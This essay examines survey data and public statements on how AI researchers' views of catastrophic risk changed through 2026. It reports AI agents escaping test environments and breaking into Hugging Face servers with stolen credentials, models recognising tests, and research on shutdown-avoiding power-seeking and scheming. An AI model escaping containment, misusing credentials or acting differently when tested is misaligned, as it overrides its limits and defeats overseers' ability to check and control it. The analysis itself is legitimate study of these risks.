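Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. That is roughly 40 people who went up and 29 who went down, a split that chance alone would produce about one time in five. Surveying a new sample each time would have shown a small upward drift, but not that a quarter of the panel had made large changes, many of them downwards. Some of those changes must be noise, since few people could reproduce a spread of probabilities over several levels after nine months.

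The shift looks clearer in the level that each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" a year later. The gap between their average and the experts' fell from 0.36 to 0.17 points. In the 2023 debate, eight weeks of argument barely moved the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe. The panel answered a different question, about importance, so the two results don't show that nine months of new AI models changed minds more than argument did.

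The panel also has weaknesses. People who agree to forecast AI every month are unusually interested in it, and the practice may change how they think. The comparison excludes those who dropped out before the second round. It also covers only nine months, while the first and third AI Impacts surveys were seven years apart.

### Important is not the same as dangerous

Someone who moves AI from level 8 to level 9 expects it to matter more, but not necessarily to do more harm. Agriculture, the example of a 9, is generally considered a good thing. In the same wave, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

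A few weeks later the panel answered questions about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as AI killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It asked for separate estimates for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median expert estimate of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
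|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert thought AI would account for about two thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century if progress was rapid, and about 30% if it was slow. Experts also put a 62% chance on a much smaller disaster by 2050, an accident or attack in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The public put that chance at 35%, although it was less hopeful than the experts about AI overall.

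These percentages can't be compared directly with those from other surveys because the definitions of catastrophe differ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* set the threshold at a million deaths, while the panel's definition requires about 800 million. The AI Impacts extinction question has an even higher threshold for deaths, but it also includes humanity's permanent loss of power, which might not kill anyone.

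### How much of the change is about timing

Progress has changed researchers' timelines most. The AI Impacts forecast date for machines that could do every task was 2061 in 2016, about 2060 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023. The expected wait for human-level AI fell by one to five decades in that last year, depending on the definition (AI Impacts). The median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change.

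These two results are more compatible than they seem. Suppose a researcher thinks human-level AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it arrives, and a 40% chance of arriving by 2100. The risk of catastrophe by 2100 is then 4%. If new models persuade the researcher that arrival by 2100 is 80% likely, that risk doubles to 8%. The 10% stays the same, because the new models provide no evidence about whether human-level AI is dangerous once it exists. Most of the AI Impacts questions about catastrophe have no deadline, so they come close to measuring the 10%.

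A person can sound much more alarmed after changing their mind only about timing. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment non-profit, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Some years earlier, according to Alexander, Christiano had already put the chance of doom shortly after human-level AI arrives at about 50%, so his warning may be new mainly in its timing.

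The panel's answers suggest a second route from speed to danger. Forecasters on both sides wrote that rapid progress is riskier because governments and society have less time to adapt. On that view the 10% should itself rise as the date comes closer. For a rough idea of the combined effect, imagine someone who accepts the panel's medians and considers only the two scenarios. If they think rapid progress has a 25% chance, their overall risk by 2100 is:

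0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% increases the total risk by half, to 6%, even with no new argument about alignment or misuse.

The panel's published figures don't suit this calculation because they aren't probabilities that a scenario will happen. In the first wave, panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario had come closest to the truth. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first presented as a probability. It corrected the description in December 2025 after critics pointed out that someone who is 51% sure that three in ten panellists will choose "rapid" and someone who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot, such as household robots that could make coffee, and that there was no slower option. The institute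 replied that panellists were only choosing the closest match.

In the University College London survey, researchers who believed that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). Some people who are confident that powerful AI is coming are evidently enthusiastic about it, while others dread it, so shorter timelines alone won't make a whole field more worried.

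Forecasters also seem to have been slow to learn how fast AI is progressing. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert takes. All three groups' median forecasts were between three and four hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that reliability.

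Stephanie Chan, one of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that progress kept surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". Someone who keeps being surprised in this way should raise their forecasts until progress is as likely to fall short of them as to exceed them.

### Support for slowing down

The typical estimate of extinction risk moved little, but opinion on slowing AI development seems to have shifted surprisingly far. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 675 people said what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower than the current pace, 27% the current pace and 38% faster. In the London survey, roughly four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% were in favour (Tech Brew). In November 2026, Sandle reported the survey in which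 more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

The figures 35%, 40% and 50% come from three different questions put to three different samples, so they don't reliably show a trend. The most important difference in wording is the word "frontier". A researcher can consistently want faster progress in medical imaging and slower progress on the largest general-purpose models, and would have counted as a supporter of speed in 2023. A news summary of one survey is also weak evidence about a whole field. Support for a slowdown has probably grown by some unknown amount, since only a large difference in wording could account for the whole gap.

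The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are firmer evidence of what particular people will publicly endorse. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, so that slowing down would be an option. In 2016, half of the AI Impacts respondents thought it unlikely that the standard argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was broadly correct. Some signatories may once have agreed with that half. But a petition records only those who sign it, so it can't show what share of their colleagues declined.

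### Did the incidents of 2025 and 2026 move sceptics?

Sceptics in the 2023 debate said a demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise their concern more than any theory would. By September 2026, new warnings from researchers and a series of incidents had pushed the risk of self-improving AI into the centre of public debate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

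No survey seems to have questioned the same doubtful researchers before and after, so it is unknown whether the sceptics did what they had predicted. The closest evidence is a guess about a different group. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a survey of national security practitioners that closed before several cybersecurity incidents in which companies lost control of frontier models. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, was sure the incidents "would have influenced the results". She may well be right, since many respondents had already revised their predictions in the preceding months, but people whose job is to watch for threats are not a good stand-in for sceptical computer scientists.

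The forecasting panel shows how differently people can interpret the same event. Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model before the panel's June 2026 survey wave closed. Panellists who expected early government restrictions on AI releases took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others, who expected restrictions to come late, argued that companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of government action (Forecasting Research Institute). The panellists were forecasting regulation rather than danger, but a sceptic about danger could similarly treat an incident that testers caught as proof that testing works.

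The institute could settle much of this simply by asking the panel the same questions again, since its members estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe in May and June 2026, before the alarm of that September. It should identify the sceptics by their answers to a different question about risk, because people chosen for unusually low answers tend to give higher ones the next time even if nothing has happened. It should also ask separately how soon they expect powerful AI, so that a sceptic who only expects it sooner than before is not counted as one who has come to think it dangerous.

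## AI researchers who publicly changed their minds

Surveys of AI researchers show how a group's estimates changed, but seldom why. Some well-known researchers have explained in interviews and essays what changed their minds, and in autumn 2026 employees of the leading AI companies began warning the public about the systems they were building. These accounts give reasons, but people often misremember what they used to believe, and anyone who has taken a public stand has a motive to describe the change in a way that supports that stand.

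### What changed Hinton's mind

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In May 2023 Hinton announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He now guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

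Hinton has given two main reasons for changing his mind. Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which suggested to him that it understood the joke. He had also been studying how to run AI on low-power hardware that works more like a brain, and realized that because no two such machines would be exactly alike, one could teach another only slowly, as people do. Identical copies of a digital model, by contrast, can each study different material and then pool the changes to their internal connections, so every copy gains what all of them learned. Hinton had long assumed that computers would improve by becoming more like brains, but he now suspected that they already had a better way of learning.

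Both reasons concern how capable AI will become and how soon. Hinton had already been pessimistic for years about what it would do with its abilities. In 2015 he told the New Yorker that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He said he continued his work because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". His change of mind in 2023 was therefore mostly about timing. The 2015 interview is better evidence of his earlier views than anything he has said since, because he gave it before he had a change of mind to explain.

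Hinton's public estimate of the danger also reflects other experts' opinions. He has said that he would personally put the risk above 50%, but that he usually says 10% to 20% because other experts he respects are less worried. It is reasonable to take their opinions into account, but anyone who averages his public figure with theirs counts their opinions twice.

### Bengio on his own resistance

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had known the arguments about AI risk for years without acting on them. He says ChatGPT, released in November 2022, changed his mind. At first he concentrated on what it could not do. Within a few months he concluded that machines able to pass for human in conversation had arrived much earlier than he expected, and he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful ones. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that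 human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might be only years or a couple of decades away. The shorter timeline made the arguments he already knew about alignment and misuse urgent for him.

In August 2023 Yoshua Bengio published an essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, on why he and his colleagues had found these risks so hard to accept. He wrote that researchers, himself included, take pride in work they believe will help people. They find it painful to consider that the same work might do terrible harm, and are tempted to prefer arguments that make the worry go away.

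His essay is a rare description of motivated reasoning by someone who thinks he engaged in it. It does not help to decide who is right, because a sceptic whose doubts were correct would also find it painful to believe the danger was real. The pressure can also push the other way, because a scientist who has publicly warned about a danger would be embarrassed to conclude that it was small.

People are often wrong about what influenced them, even when they have no reputation at stake. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. Bengio may be right that ChatGPT changed his mind, but he might also underrate the effect of Hinton and other friends becoming worried at about the same time.

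### LeCun and the same evidence

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, saw the same systems and was not persuaded. He has argued since then that language models learn mostly from text, understand little about the physical world and plan badly, so human-level AI will need new ideas. He also thinks intelligence does not bring a desire for power. In his view, people want to dominate because they evolved as social animals, but engineers can choose an AI's objectives, add guardrails and make it safer step by step, as they did with jet engines.

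An AI system's explanation of a joke impressed Hinton, but experts can draw different conclusions from it. The explanation is strong evidence of understanding if only a system that understands jokes could explain them. LeCun thinks a system can produce fluent text with very little understanding, so for him the explanation is almost no evidence of understanding. More examples of fluent text would not have resolved the disagreement, which was about whether fluency is evidence of understanding.

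Later events have weakened LeCun's first argument more than his second. AI has improved sharply since late 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and much of that progress has come from the kind of model he considered a dead end. His argument about motives does not depend on how capable AI is, but it addresses only a desire for power, and an AI could do damage without one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this to get information for a task, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). LeCun could reply that better guardrails would fix this fault in current designs.

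All three men had interests at stake. Alexander points out that LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. That was true of Hinton only after he resigned from Google, where he had worked for a decade and where he changed his mind. He resigned at an age when many people have retired, so he probably sacrificed less than a mid-career researcher would have.

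### Becoming less worried

Alex Turner moved in the other direction, at least for a time. He was the lead author of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which proved that, in many simple mathematical worlds, the best way to pursue most goals is to keep options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. People often cited the paper as support for instrumental convergence.

In March 2024, Turner published an essay called *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He warned that his theorems describe systems that pursue a goal perfectly, which training does not necessarily produce. Rewards during training strengthen some patterns of behaviour, but the AI need not end up wanting the reward. He also rejected the argument that AI will probably scheme against people because more of its possible goals favour scheming than not. Counting possibilities does not show which ones training will select.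 For example, there are far more ways for an AI to memorise its training examples than to learn the general rule behind them, yet it often learns the rule.

Turner's account is unusually credible because he was criticising the use of his own best-known result. He remained concerned that people would deliberately turn AI models into agents and give them large projects. By September 2026 he had left Google DeepMind and "also sounded the alarm", according to CBS News' *Two former AI researchers on potential threat from AI* (2026). This is not necessarily a reversal, because companies had built many such agents by then.

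Bengio has become more hopeful too. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build an AI that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. In January 2026 he told Fortune magazine that this work had made him much more optimistic. He has an interest in his project succeeding, but he gave a specific technical reason that other researchers can examine.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

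On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that he also thought Anthropic was racing because it believed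 it was the only responsible AI company.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was doing its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, estimated the chance of human extinction to be at least 10%, a figure he called "ridiculously high". His comments appeared in a series of videos of current and former AI company staff collected by the safety non-profit Palisade Research.

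These researchers cited fast progress, the summer's security incidents and the difficulty of testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, within about a week of each other, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Coxon says in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) that it is now "just a daily fact" of the work that models recognise when someone is testing them.

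Good test results are less reassuring when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a dangerous model behaves well only when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, its chance of passing ten in a row is about one in 1,000, so ten passes are strong evidence that a model is safe. If it recognises 90% of them, the chance rises to 35%, and ten passes are very weak evidence. A researcher who learned that models had become better at spotting tests should therefore worry more, even if no model had done anything wrong.

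Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

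The report drew on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but not enough to establish what share of several thousand employees "many" refers to. It also concerned a narrower belief than Hubinger's, since someone can think a particular model is unsafe to release this year without expecting AI to kill everyone.

### Changed beliefs and newly voiced ones

Most of the public warnings of 2026 do not show that anyone had changed their mind. Hubinger co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about how an AI might acquire goals of its own and behave well during training to protect them. Nanda had worked on AI safety for years. Both men chose their jobs at least partly because they were already worried. In September, they stated a number to a much larger audience than before.

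Some participants spoke of a duty to the public rather than of new evidence. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind and took part in the video project, said, "It's on me and the rest of the field to be direct".

More AI researchers can start warning about risks publicly even if none of them has changed their mind. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers are seriously worried, but only 1% of them, or three people, say so publicly. If a colleague's resignation makes speaking out more acceptable and the share rises to 10%, 30 people will speak publicly, although the number of worried researchers is still 300.

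Coxon's case is less clear. His job was to make models more capable, which didn't presuppose the danger, and he described reaching a breaking point as models became harder to monitor and the pressure to compete grew. But he had joined Anthropic only four months earlier, and there is no published estimate from before he joined. He may have become more worried there, or he may have been just as worried before and stopped believing that his employer would handle the danger well.

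The November report is better evidence of change because it says employees "no longer" believed the models could be released safely. They were also reacting to specific test results. A dated record of their earlier opinions would be even more convincing, and companies could keep such records by asking staff for anonymous risk estimates every few months.

### Pay, equity and safety teams

Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Most people who had resigned from other AI companies over safety had presumably waited until their shares vested. However, Coxon still has a financial interest in the industry because he holds shares in OpenAI.

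Another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Alexander. OpenAI later dropped such clauses. A willingness to lose money is good evidence that someone is sincere but weaker evidence that they are right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

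Owning shares in an AI company can affect what employees believe as well as what they say. Employees whose wealth depends on the company's value have a reason to think its plans will turn out well, and they have more to lose by concluding otherwise as the company grows. This could bias people who work on AI capabilities towards reassuring conclusions about risk. Safety researchers hold shares too, but they also have a professional interest in finding that the risks are serious.

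Joining a safety team lets worried employees act on their concern while keeping their salary, colleagues and access to the most advanced models. This makes it much easier for them to accept that their work is dangerous. Joe Carlsmith, who in 2022 had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI above 10%, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. He wrote that he spoke only for himself, but that he had shown the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it. Readers can't tell what effect, if any, this had, but it shows that even a frank personal account may pass through an employer first.

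A researcher can work for a company they consider dangerous without being inconsistent. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that their safety work lowers it by a hundredth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives on average. If their work instead helps the company move faster and raises the risk by the same amount, it would cause as many deaths on average. The decision depends on whether their work raises or lowers the risk, and nobody can measure so small an effect, which makes motivated reasoning easy.

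### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting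 safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. A company developing dangerous technology needs rules about confidential material, and a safety researcher can break them. A company can also enforce such rules more strictly against people who cause it trouble.

Whichever account is true, the dismissals could affect what other employees say. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement over safety. Employees who can't tell what they are allowed to say may avoid saying anything that might be forbidden. If so, a drop in warnings from OpenAI's staff in the following months would be poor evidence that they had become less worried.

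### Hype, regulatory capture and group pressure

Sceptics have long suspected that warnings from AI companies are advertising, since a product that could destroy humanity must be very powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and staff in the Palisade videos said the same of theirs. Sceptics also suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies promote rules that shut out smaller rivals. *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that the warnings may also distract people who take them at face value from real risks such as economic disruption.

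Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be foolish. The second point is well documented for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He took part in a long recorded discussion of AI risk in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, and in 2017 he spoke publicly of wanting AI organisations to cooperate on safety. Anthropic did not exist then, so he can't have invented the belief to raise its value.

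But a company can still benefit commercially from a sincere, long-held belief, and sincerity does not explain when the company chooses to publicise it. In September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Such a warning seems unlikely to help sell shares, though companies also disclose risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

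Coxon's own proposals fit the capture theory badly. Grayson (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* that Coxon told an audience at Stanford University in November that governments should limit training to 5% of AI computing power. Such a limit would restrict the largest companies most. He also said their support for slowing down was "lip service" meant to keep worried staff from leaving. If he is right, the companies' warnings are partly aimed at their own employees, which the usual theories about hype don't account for.

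Group pressure is harder to rule out. Many of the people who spoke out know each other, and they did so within weeks of one another. Palisade was looking for employees willing to warn the public, so its videos are not evidence of how common their views are. But those employees said that AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, so there is also some pressure to stay silent. Comparing anonymous estimates of the risk with public ones would show which pressure is stronger. Lower anonymous estimates would suggest that staff exaggerate in public to fit in, while higher ones would suggest that they understate the risk because they fear the consequences of speaking out.

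None of these suspicions addresses whether the warnings are correct. Franzen (2026) argues against them directly in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He thinks that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could use other AI systems to fight back. Franzen, a journalist, assumes that intelligence brings good values, which neither LeCun nor the worried researchers take for granted. He is more worried about people using AI to hurt one another, a concern that many AI researchers share.

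### Leaving, switching and staying

Researchers who reached similar conclusions about the danger responded differently. Hinton left his employer and gave talks. Bengio stayed at his university and redirected his research to safety. Coxon said he was leaving the industry and called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Hubinger, who said Coxon was right, remained at Anthropic.

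Amodei also stayed and kept building AI. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He published an essay calling for companies to slow down together, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed. Both companies launched new models the same month, although OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one. Irving thinks AI companies exaggerate how much they need each other's agreement before slowing down. They would have a good excuse for continuing if stopping alone merely gave the lead to a less careful rival, but that belief is also convenient for a company in the lead.

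Hinton told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. The argument is old, and biologists said much the same to Rappert and Dando. The biologists who gave up mirror bacteria had an easier choice, since hardly anyone was competing to build them and nobody had become rich from the work.

Two days after Coxon resigned, the technology journalist Forlini complained that Coxon's warning alarmed people without telling them what to do (Forlini (2026)). By November Coxon had a list of policies, including monitoring of AI chips and an international agency to enforce the limit on training. His advice to individual researchers was less clear. Asked at Stanford what students should do with their careers, he said that technically minded people had about a year to contribute at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic before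 AI took over the work of improving itself. He had resigned from one of those companies two months earlier. He said he still felt he was "shouting into the wind".

There is no public count of how many of Coxon's former colleagues resigned, moved to safety work or turned down a project after September. The companies could get these numbers from their personnel records, and comparing them with the previous year's would reveal more about how researchers acted than another round of public estimates.
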